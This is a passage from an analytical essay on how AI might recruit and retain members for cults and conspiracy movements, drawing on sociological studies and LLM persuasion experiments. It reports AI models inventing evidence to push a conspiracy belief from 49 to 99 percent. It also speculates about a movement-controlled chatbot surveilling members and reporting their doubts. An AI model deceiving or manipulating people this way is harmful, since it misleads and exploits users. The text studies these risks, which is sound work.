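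Bans may do more to stop a movement from reaching new people than to break up the existing group. Yet the share of Americans who agreed with PRRI's statements rose after January 2021, even though Trump had left office without the promised storm and Twitter had removed many accounts. Public agreement evidently did not depend on the communities that Reddit and Twitter had banned.

### Agreement without membership

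The internet made it much easier for movements to reach people and for people with unusual beliefs to find one another. It also let a new movement spread across a country in months. But it does not seem to have made many more people inclined to believe in conspiracy theories, and most people who joined the forums already held suitable views. QAnon grew rapidly and levelled off early, as the model of machine recruiting predicts when contacts multiply but the number of people willing to join stays the same.

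An obvious objection is that a survey answer is not membership. The number of QAnon supporters depends heavily on what they have to do to be counted:

| What people did | When | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with PRRI's statements | 2021 | 41 million |
| Called themselves believers in QAnon | May 2021 | 15 million |
| Took part in r/GreatAwakening | Before the September 2018 ban | 24,569 |
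| Left Reddit and moved to Voat | After the ban | 7,900 |

The first figure comes from The Salt Lake Tribune (2022), which quotes PRRI's research director. The second is 6 percent of the same adult population. The forum was only one of QAnon's meeting places, and the dates differ, so the table does not show what share of believers became active. Still, one forum drew about ten times as many people as the Unification Church had American members. Telegram, a lightly moderated messaging app, has hosted larger groups. *New world order, globalism and QAnon communities on Brazilian Telegram* (2024) found 217 communities with 718,246 users between them, though people who belonged to several may be counted more than once.

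Joining a Telegram group takes one tap, which is much less commitment than Miss Lee's converts showed when they gave up their wages. Surveys and user counts don't measure total conversion, so it is still unknown whether the internet raised the limit on it. The family accounts in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* suggest that radical beliefs and radical behaviour are partly separate. The two appeared together in only 32.6 percent of the profiles, even though all the families had noticed something badly wrong.

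Weak belief can still do harm when many people share it. In May 2021, 24 percent of Americans agreed that the coronavirus was being used to force a dangerous and unnecessary vaccine on them. If one in ten of them had refused the vaccine for that reason (an invented share), about 6 million adults would have gone without it. They wouldn't have needed to join a group, give it money or believe the theory for more than a few months.

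## How long do converts stay?

A false belief about a vaccine can cause harm within a few months, but a movement that relies on its members' money and labour has to keep them for longer. Doubling how long members stay would enlarge the movement as much as doubling the number it recruits.

### A thousand workshop guests

The best-known figures on attrition come from the Unification Church in Britain. Barker tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Roughly one in ten joined, and most of those left of their own accord within two years. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* reproduces more detailed figures from Barker's 1989 book. Of 1,000 people who attended an overnight programme, about 900 had nothing more to do with the movement, 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members in 1981.

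Other writers give different versions of this funnel. Sexton (1984) gives one in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's first book on the movement. Iannaccone, who relied on the same book, gives another.

| Version | Joined for more than a week | Members after one year | Members after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barker's 1989 figures | 8% | not given | under 4% |
| Sexton | 10% | not given | 4% |
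| Iannaccone | "fewer than 25 percent" | 5% | not given |

The three versions agree on how many people stayed and differ mainly on how many joined. "Fewer than 25 percent" is true of 8 or 10 percent, but a reader could easily take it to mean that almost a quarter of the guests joined. That would change the calculated dropout rate. If 80 of 1,000 guests joined and 50 remained after a year, 38 percent of the recruits had left. If 250 had joined, the loss would have been 80 percent. Barker's own figures support the lower rate.

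The share of people who stayed is much smaller if we count everyone who visited one of the movement's centres. According to Iannaccone, fewer than one visitor in 200 was still in the movement two years later. If 40 of the 1,000 workshop guests remained, the centres must have received more than 8,000 visitors, at least 7,000 of whom never attended a workshop. Barker estimated that by the mid-1980s at least 999 of every 1,000 people who had visited in 1979 were outside the movement, which would leave no more than about eight of the 8,000.

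High turnover helps explain why the British movement stayed so small. When people disputed Barker's count of fewer than 150 members, she pointed out that hundreds could have joined without raising the total, because so many left. This roughly fits her figures, since 80 recruits a year, each staying just under two years, would keep membership at about 150. But the 80 came only from workshops around London, so the true turnover may have been faster. Outsiders could easily miss this turnover because converts were more likely to be counted than people who left (Barker, 2018, *The Unification Church*).

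The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at about the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers. But if people joined at the rate she found, only about ten of the 104 would have done so, too few to show how long American converts usually stayed.

Some critics of cults think these numbers show how effective the Unification Church was. The psychologist Michael Langone and others compare the almost 4 percent of workshop guests who stayed with the roughly 1 percent of people who came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings. Graham's converts went home to their families and jobs, while the people who stayed in the Unification Church became full-time missionaries. The critics add that a technique can work on some people even if it fails on most.

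The two percentages measure different things. Workshop guests had already agreed to spend a night with the movement, so visitors to its centres are a closer match for a stadium crowd. Fewer than 0.5 percent of those visitors stayed for two years. The workshop guests who stayed had also experienced far more than one overnight programme by the time Barker counted them. But walking to the front of a stadium is a much smaller step than giving up a career, and nobody knows how many of Graham's listeners would have given up theirs for him.

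### The revolving door

James Beckford, another British sociologist, estimated in 1985 that about 75 percent of the Unification Church's British recruits left within a year, a pattern he called a "revolving door". His estimate is about twice the rate in the funnel above, perhaps because it included people who left within days. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* lists many other studies that report high attrition, including a 1982 participation survey by Bird and Reimer, who worked in Canada.

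Beckford interviewed 26 former members and found that they seldom left because of disbelief. They complained of exhaustion, poor food and constant fundraising, and of rigid leaders who lived better than their followers. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time, then left on impulse after a chance conversation, some unaccustomed freedom or a bout of homesickness. They seem to have left the group before they had fully rejected its doctrine, much as Lofland and Stark's converts had joined their friends before they accepted it.

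CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a "honeymoon" during which a convert enjoys new ideas and new friends. It gradually fades as the convert learns what the group had not mentioned and what its way of life requires. Sexton reports that 18 percent of American members admitted to Barker that they learned only after joining that the group was Moon's church. But they were still members when Barker asked them, so the discovery had not driven them out.

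Early departures also make it hard to judge whether deprogramming worked. In a survey of 94 parents published in 1984, converts went back to the group, at least temporarily, after 37 percent of forced deprogrammings. More than half of Barker's recruits left within two years without being deprogrammed, so some of the converts who stayed out after deprogramming might have left anyway. Barker also found that converts who returned after a failed deprogramming were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. The attempt could therefore break one of the relationships most likely to draw them out of the group.

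In the illustrative model of machine recruiting used earlier, the movement's eventual size depends heavily on how fast people leave. If half of all converts leave within two years, the yearly departure rate, δ, is about 0.35. If three-quarters leave within one year, it is about 1.39. Suppose that 10 million people are willing to join and that machines could convert a million a year at first. The movement would settle at 2.2 million members at the slower departure rate and 670,000 at the faster one.

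Attrition matters less when machines can recruit people faster than members leave. With a million willing people and up to 10 million conversions a year, the same two departure rates give 967,000 and 878,000 members. But the machines would have to keep winning back former members, and those who left tired and resentful might refuse to return.

### Relatives inside the group

Everton describes a "doomsday" group, studied by Stark and Bainbridge, that had formed mainly among relatives. Members with relatives in the group were much more likely to stay than those without. Of the leaders' direct kin, 14 percent left, compared with 25 percent of people related to those kin but not to the leaders, such as in-laws. Two-thirds of the members with no relatives in the group left.

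Someone who leaves a faith their family shares may have to give up the family too. But the leaders' relatives may also have had more influence in the group, or already believed more firmly, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from family ties. Everton cites similar results for voluntary organizations in general. Pamela Popielarz and Miller McPherson found in 1995 that organizations lose members at their edges faster than those at their core. People at the edge have fewer friends inside and more outside, so other groups compete more strongly for their time.

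Departures can cause further departures. Everton retells the story of a Seattle church whose founder, an African-American pastor, spent a year recruiting Black and white charter members. At its first public service, the congregation was split almost evenly between the two groups. A few white members left because they felt like outsiders, which left the remaining white members with fewer friends in the church and more reason to feel like outsiders too. Within three years, fewer than ten white members remained. A movement that has lost its most sociable members may therefore keep shrinking after the original trouble has passed.

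Family ties do not keep everyone in, however. Barker reports that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to Unification Church members have left the movement. They had known its teaching all their lives, but unlike their parents they had not chosen the movement, and many probably had friends outside it.

### Why strict rules can keep people

Beckford's informants left partly because the movement asked so much of them. But a less demanding movement might not keep its members longer. Iannaccone, like Stark, argues that strict rules, such as restrictions on diet, dress and sexual conduct, strengthen a group by keeping out free riders.

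Church members create together much of what they enjoy there, such as hymn singing, so a church is more rewarding when everyone takes part. A rule that makes it awkward to spend time with outsiders is a much greater burden for people who attend occasionally than for those whose lives already centre on the church.

Suppose that a service is worth 20 points to each person when everyone takes part, but only 10 when half the congregation merely watches. The church then adopts an inconvenient dress code, which costs keen members 5 points and half-hearted ones 12. The half-hearted members now lose more than they gain, so they leave. The keen members are left with

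20 − 5 = 15 points,

compared with 10 before. They are better off under the rule even though the rule itself is useless.

Surveys are consistent with this account. Members of strict churches give more money, and the giving is spread more evenly, so the higher average doesn't come only from a few large donors. They also spend more time with fellow members and less in secular organizations. This evidence can't show whether strictness makes people more committed or drives out the less committed, but the theory predicts that it does both.

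Strictness should therefore produce many early departures, followed by long membership for those who remain. That fits what is known of the Unification Church.

### Brainwashing as a way of keeping members

Benjamin Zablocki, one of the few sociologists who defended the idea of brainwashing, used the word for something that happens to people after they join a group. Zablocki (2005) offers no hypotheses about how groups find recruits. He assumes that a charismatic leader can attract followers without any special technique, and that modern cities always contain plenty of seekers. He tries to explain how some of those followers become what he calls "deployable agents", people so obedient that they will carry out orders even when nobody is watching.

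In this account, the group first strips away a member's old identity. It alternates between attacking the member and showing affection, and demands repeated confessions. The member comes to rely on the group for beliefs as well as comfort, and finally feels reborn. By then they accept whatever the leader currently teaches and cannot bear the thought of being shunned.

The process works by raising exit costs, meaning what a member would lose by leaving. Zablocki suggests measuring them by the smallest bribe that would get a member to leave, so someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would hold out for $1 million. In a religious movement, most of these losses are emotional or spiritual, which makes it harder to put a dollar figure on them. If exit costs are high enough, a member may obey even a dangerous order because leaving seems worse.

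This version of brainwashing is compatible with Barker's funnel, because a group could lose nine recruits in ten and still have great power over the tenth. But Dick Anthony, a psychologist and critic of the theory, argued that if controlling groups trapped people, they should lose a smaller share of their members than other new religions do. Zablocki conceded that there was no evidence of this, but replied that turnover was the wrong measure, because many organizations lose most of their members while keeping a devoted core. He said researchers should instead compare how hard the same person would find it to leave before and after the process. That would be a fair test, but few groups would be likely to allow it.

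Scholars have also disagreed about what they were testing, even about whether "brainwashing" referred to a psychological condition or a social programme (*Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, 2020). The idea of exit costs is useful under either definition. *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), an earlier article by Zablocki, treats brainwashing as only one of the things that make leaving hard.

Ordinary life in a movement can also make it harder to leave. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, new Unification Church members typically lived in a centre or with a travelling fundraising team and worked full time for the movement. After some time, Moon might match them with a partner they had never met. CREST lists a spouse, children and a home among the things that make leaving harder, along with the friendships and family ties that converts have already given up. Someone who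 left after ten years might have to find a job, a home and new friends all at once.

Members who married did seem to stay. *Survey of the Unification Church 1982 Marriages*, published on a website connected with the movement, had 294 respondents, and 82 percent of them still considered themselves members. They had an average of 2.5 children, so several years must have passed since the weddings. By contrast, fewer than half of Barker's recruits stayed for two years.

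Marriage may explain only part of this gap. People could marry in the movement only if they had already stayed for a while, and those who later left may have been harder to survey. The question also measured only a weak form of commitment, since most respondents were no longer missionaries. Some may have stayed members in name because returning to ordinary jobs and homes had removed many of the hardships Beckford's informants complained about.

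### When the world does not end

In *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter predicted that when a movement's date for the end of the world passes, some believers will stay and start looking for converts. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that it was false, and it seems more likely to be true if other people come to believe it too.

They thought this would happen only if believers had one another's support. In their account, members who waited for the flood together kept their faith, while those who waited alone mostly lost it. This would be useful evidence about whether company can help people keep a belief that the facts contradict, and so about whether a chatbot might do the same. But Kelly found that the group dissolved, which leaves little reason to trust their account.

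Larger movements left better records. The American followers of William Miller, a Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. Most of them gave up the belief afterwards, but a few decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this small group. It had about 3,500 members when it was founded in 1863 and now has more than 20 million. A movement can survive losing most of its followers if those who remain agree on an explanation and start recruiting again.

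Jehovah's Witnesses have published membership figures for decades, so the effect of a disappointed hope is easier to trace. In the late 1960s their publications encouraged them to expect that the world might end around 1975, which they calculated to be 6,000 years after Adam's creation. According to their annual reports, the Witnesses baptized about 295,000 people in 1975 but only about 95,000 in 1978. The number of active Witnesses, a little over two million, fell by about 1 percent in 1977 and slightly more in 1978, then began to grow again.

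In 1977 the Witnesses baptized 124,000 people and still shrank by 21,000, so roughly 145,000, or nearly 7 percent of the membership, must have died or stopped being active. The same calculation gives about 6 percent for 1975, before the disappointment could have had much effect. The failed date therefore seems to have discouraged newcomers much more than it drove out members. Existing members often had family and friends in the movement, and Witnesses avoid expelled members, so a doubter had good reason to keep quiet.

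The Unification Church also survived a failed prediction, but there is no sign that the failure set off a burst of recruiting. Miss Lee had taught that the world would be restored by 1967. Barker estimates that the movement had some scores of Western converts during the 1960s and perhaps a couple of hundred by the end of the decade. It became widely known in the West only in the early 1970s, after Moon moved to the United States and went on speaking tours.

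### What could a machine supply?

Of the things that keep converts in a group, AI could most easily provide constant contact and reassurance. Beckford's informants often left in a moment of loneliness or after talking with an outsider, when no member was there to persuade them to stay. A chatbot could be available at those moments. After a failed prophecy, it could also offer every member an explanation within minutes, before they heard one another's doubts.

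Attention may not have to be given in person. CREST includes intense virtual contact among the things that can make a new recruit feel welcome and special. But recruits get this attention during the honeymoon period, and it is unclear whether more of it would make that period last longer. Participants in the British chatbot trial enjoyed the conversations less as the weeks went by, even while they became more attached.

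A chatbot might also become the only place where a member could admit to doubts. When Barker lived among Unification Church members, she found that some would discuss things with her that they could not discuss with anyone else, because they thought of outsiders as satanic and other members might feel obliged to report them to the leaders. An independent chatbot could offer a similar outlet and might make it easier to leave, but one that the movement controlled could report every doubt as it arose.

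Marriage, shared work and a common household need other people, but an AI could help arrange them. The Unification Church already lets members who want to marry post their details online for matchmakers and potential partners, and an AI could do the matching. It could also find members jobs in one another's businesses or places in shared houses. The AI would then be helping to build a community whose members stayed because of their ties to one another rather than to the AI.

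Sacrifice is harder for a chatbot to replace. A chatbot can encourage a user to give up money or friends, as Torres gave up his family, and having no one to go back to might keep that person talking to it for a while. But in Iannaccone's theory, the reward for sacrifice is the company of others who have made it too, which a lone believer doesn't get. If a chatbot's recruits were spared the long hours and poor food, they would have fewer reasons to leave, but those burdens would no longer keep half-hearted people out.

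AI might change what it costs a group to enforce obedience more than it changes what members believe. Zablocki's theory predicts that a group will brainwash its members only if doing so costs less than it saves in surveillance. If watching a member costs $1,000 a year and a $600 brainwashing programme makes watching unnecessary, the programme pays for itself within a year. But if an AI could monitor the member's messages and movements for $50 a year, brainwashing would save only that $50, so the group might settle for members who obeyed because they knew the AI was watching. Without walls or guards, though, members could escape the surveillance by throwing away their phones, so it would hold only people who already had some other reason to stay.

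## How large and how lasting are the changes of mind that machines produce?

One reason to expect AI to win few converts is that arguments may hardly matter. Experiments that measure how far AI shifts opinions can test this.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against highly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Three of the four experiments concerned policy questions. The 56 debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

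| Persuader | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

AI's estimated effect averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments. Before the second, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved only slightly, and the gain could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued against AI in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

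Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Some may have moved only from 45 to 55 on the scale, which counts as changing sides but is a small change of mind. Still, AI's lead over humans was larger among people who began by disagreeing than among those who already agreed, though those who agreed also had less room to move.

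### Why the machine won

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The researchers attribute most of AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 such claims when it could write freely and about 12 when it couldn't. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so doubling the claims from 10 to 20 was associated with about the same gain as doubling them from 20 to 40.

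Claims could persuade in several ways. Each one might add a little to the case, or a long list might simply look impressive. A longer list is also more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. Suppose that each claim has a 5 percent chance of being that argument. The chance that a conversation includes at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent with 12 claims, and

1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85 percent with 37.

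The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that people had trouble telling true claims from false ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This fits poorly with Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at filtering what they hear. People can easily check whether a claim fits their existing beliefs, but they would struggle to check 37 unfamiliar claims in 14 minutes.

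Slowing the AI down also made participants enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood, although their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost twice as much. The text format may have favoured AI too. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, much slower than ordinary speech, so a missionary talking in person could make far more claims in the same time.

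Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found no overall benefit from telling AI to rely on information. With that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 when it chose its own approach. All the models were still more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In one comparison, AI raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video.

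### Training helps more than tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments by many of the same researchers on what makes an AI more persuasive. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the first stage, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

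The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Developers can therefore train AI to produce immediate changes of opinion, as Beth Barnes expected, and even a group with little money could do it.

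Tailoring the message to each person helped much less. The researchers tried telling the AI what participants thought and why, and training it on details such as their age, gender and party. These methods added 0.4 points on average, and none added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

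These results weaken the idea that a machine could greatly enlarge a movement's pool of willing recruits by presenting its doctrine differently to each person. They don't rule it out, because adapting an argument about housing to a voter's age is a much smaller change than adapting a whole doctrine.

Combining the best model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In these conversations, nearly 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate. Lying does not seem to explain the effect, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. Models may make more mistakes when they try to produce many facts.

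### Votes, donations and petitions

People usually have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policies they have seldom considered. Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less. Pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots did the reverse. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose.

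The pro-Harris AI changed stated vote choice by only about two points. This is not directly comparable to a 13-point change in a rating, since a person can feel warmer towards a candidate without switching votes. But it shows that a sizeable shift in opinion may change few people's intentions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI increased charitable donations more than professional canvassers did. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers, paid £140 an hour, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

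AI also had large effects on petition signing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. A signature counted only if participants went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

But claim density does not explain these signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, adding 16 percentage points to the signing rate. Instructions that combined all the techniques, such as asking for small commitments first and helping people plan how they would act, added 24. People who said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign.

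Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilizing supporters, which resembles the difference between verbal and total converts. An AI that is good at winning arguments may therefore need different methods to get the people it has convinced to work or give money.

### Can argument shift a conspiracy belief?

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test because psychologists had often explained them as meeting emotional needs, which facts would do little to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 believers to discuss a conspiracy theory they accepted. They did so with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. The effect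 also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to theories about events still in progress.

The result could mean that people respond to truth, or only that they respond to whoever offers the most evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

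| AI system | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points.

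Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to spread conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. It could still select true facts that looked suspicious and leave out the context that explained them. A movement that trained its own model would have no reason to tell it to be accurate.

Truth did have some advantages. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. After arguing for a theory, the researchers' AI admitted that it had misled the participant and rebutted its own false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. The person who had become 99 percent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 percent.

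These participants started out unsure, so the experiments don't show that AI could turn a firm sceptic into a believer. Because the researchers corrected the false claims straight away, they could not find out how long the new beliefs would have lasted. The 2024 experiment did include firm believers, but the AI was arguing for the view that most people around them probably already held, whereas a movement usually has to argue against that view.

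A change of mind about one conspiracy theory is also smaller than a change of worldview. Someone can stop believing that the moon landings were faked and still distrust the government. In the 2026 experiments, a conversation about one theory slightly changed belief in others too, which is a step towards a broader change but still far from conversion.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 people who had discussed policy five to ten months earlier. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and may have been zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

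Most of the loss seems to come early. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 40 percent of the remaining effect had survived each further month, the share left after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or a hundredth of one percent. The actual figure of 14 percent, although it comes from other participants and newer models, suggests that a small part of the change wears off much more slowly. A campaign could use that part if it reached enough people, but two points of extra agreement ten months later would not keep anyone in a movement.

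The two-month effect on conspiracy beliefs in 2024 lasted better than these policy effects. One possible reason is that people who give up a conspiracy theory find that most newspapers and acquaintances agree with them, while people whom an AI has talked into an unusual policy go back to the same friends and news sources as before. If so, how long a change of mind lasts depends partly on the people around them, as it does for religious converts. But the experiments also differed in their topics, models and participants, so this explanation is only a guess.

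### Would more conversations help?

Movements do not rely on one conversation. New members of the Unification Church heard its message every day, and a chatbot could repeat itself for years. A simple calculation shows how repetition might counter the decay. Suppose that an AI moves someone by 13 points in each monthly conversation and that 40 percent of the accumulated change survives until the next one. After the second conversation, the total change is

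13 + (0.4 × 13) = 18.2 points.

It then levels off at

13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 21.7 points.

Under these assumptions, monthly repetition would sustain a larger change but would not keep increasing it. More frequent conversations could have a larger effect. But the calculation assumes that each conversation is as effective as the first, and a person who has already heard the best arguments may learn little from hearing them again. Many participants in the debater experiments returned for more sessions, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time.

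The closest test of repeated conversations is Talk2AI, an Italian project. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 770 people who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI about the same topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how strong their original arguments were and how much the AI had changed their opinion. Ratings of their original arguments typically moved by about 10 points between sessions, and people who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way. Many still said the conversations had changed their views, especially if they trusted AI.

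This is weak evidence that repetition fails. Participants rated their conviction only after a conversation, so the figures would miss any large change during the first one. The study describes no control group that talked about something else, so it cannot separate the AI's influence from ordinary changes over a month. For the same reason, it cannot establish the claim in its title that AI persuades only susceptible people. People who trust AI may be more willing to say that it influenced them.

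Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked changes of mind within a single conversation by asking people to rate their belief after every message from the AI. They sorted 84 participants into two groups. In one group of 44, people's beliefs hardly changed. The other 40 changed their beliefs a lot early on, then went part of the way back before the conversation ended.

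The people who hardly moved resemble people unwilling to join a movement, but someone who ignores an argument about social media might respond to one about religion. The sorting method will also produce two groups even if people vary along a continuum. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated that the side the AI took made a difference of 17.5 points even among the least movable quarter of participants, and 39.1 points among the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI moved more, while those who used it often moved less. Religion and political views made no reliable difference.

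### Agreement without a bond

The experiments show that people can change an opinion without first becoming attached to whoever is arguing for it, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that arguments barely matter. The AI was a stranger to the participants and had only a few minutes to form a bond with them, yet it changed many minds on policy. The number of claims it made predicted its success better than any warmth the researchers could detect. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

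These results don't refute the narrower claim that arguments seldom make people join a group. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and almost all of them were paid volunteers. In the 2025 experiments they could have stopped after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, so the conversations did hold their interest. Staying that long is still a much smaller commitment than giving up an evening every week.

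The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. AI beat professional canvassers, but nobody has tested it against a participant's brother or best friend, so these experiments cannot measure what a close relationship would add.

Participants also seemed more reluctant to publicly support a new belief than to adopt it. Costello and colleagues asked some of them to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief rose by 23 points, but the share willing to publish a post supporting it rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Arguments against a theory had a much larger effect on posting. People may worry that sharing something doubtful will hurt their reputation, and a movement needs members who will take that risk.

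Finally, participants talked to the AI without anyone there to object. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to ordinary life. They asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, after warning some of them that it was politically biased. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it rebutted none of ChatGPT's arguments. A spouse or friend could give the same warning and repeat it after every conversation.
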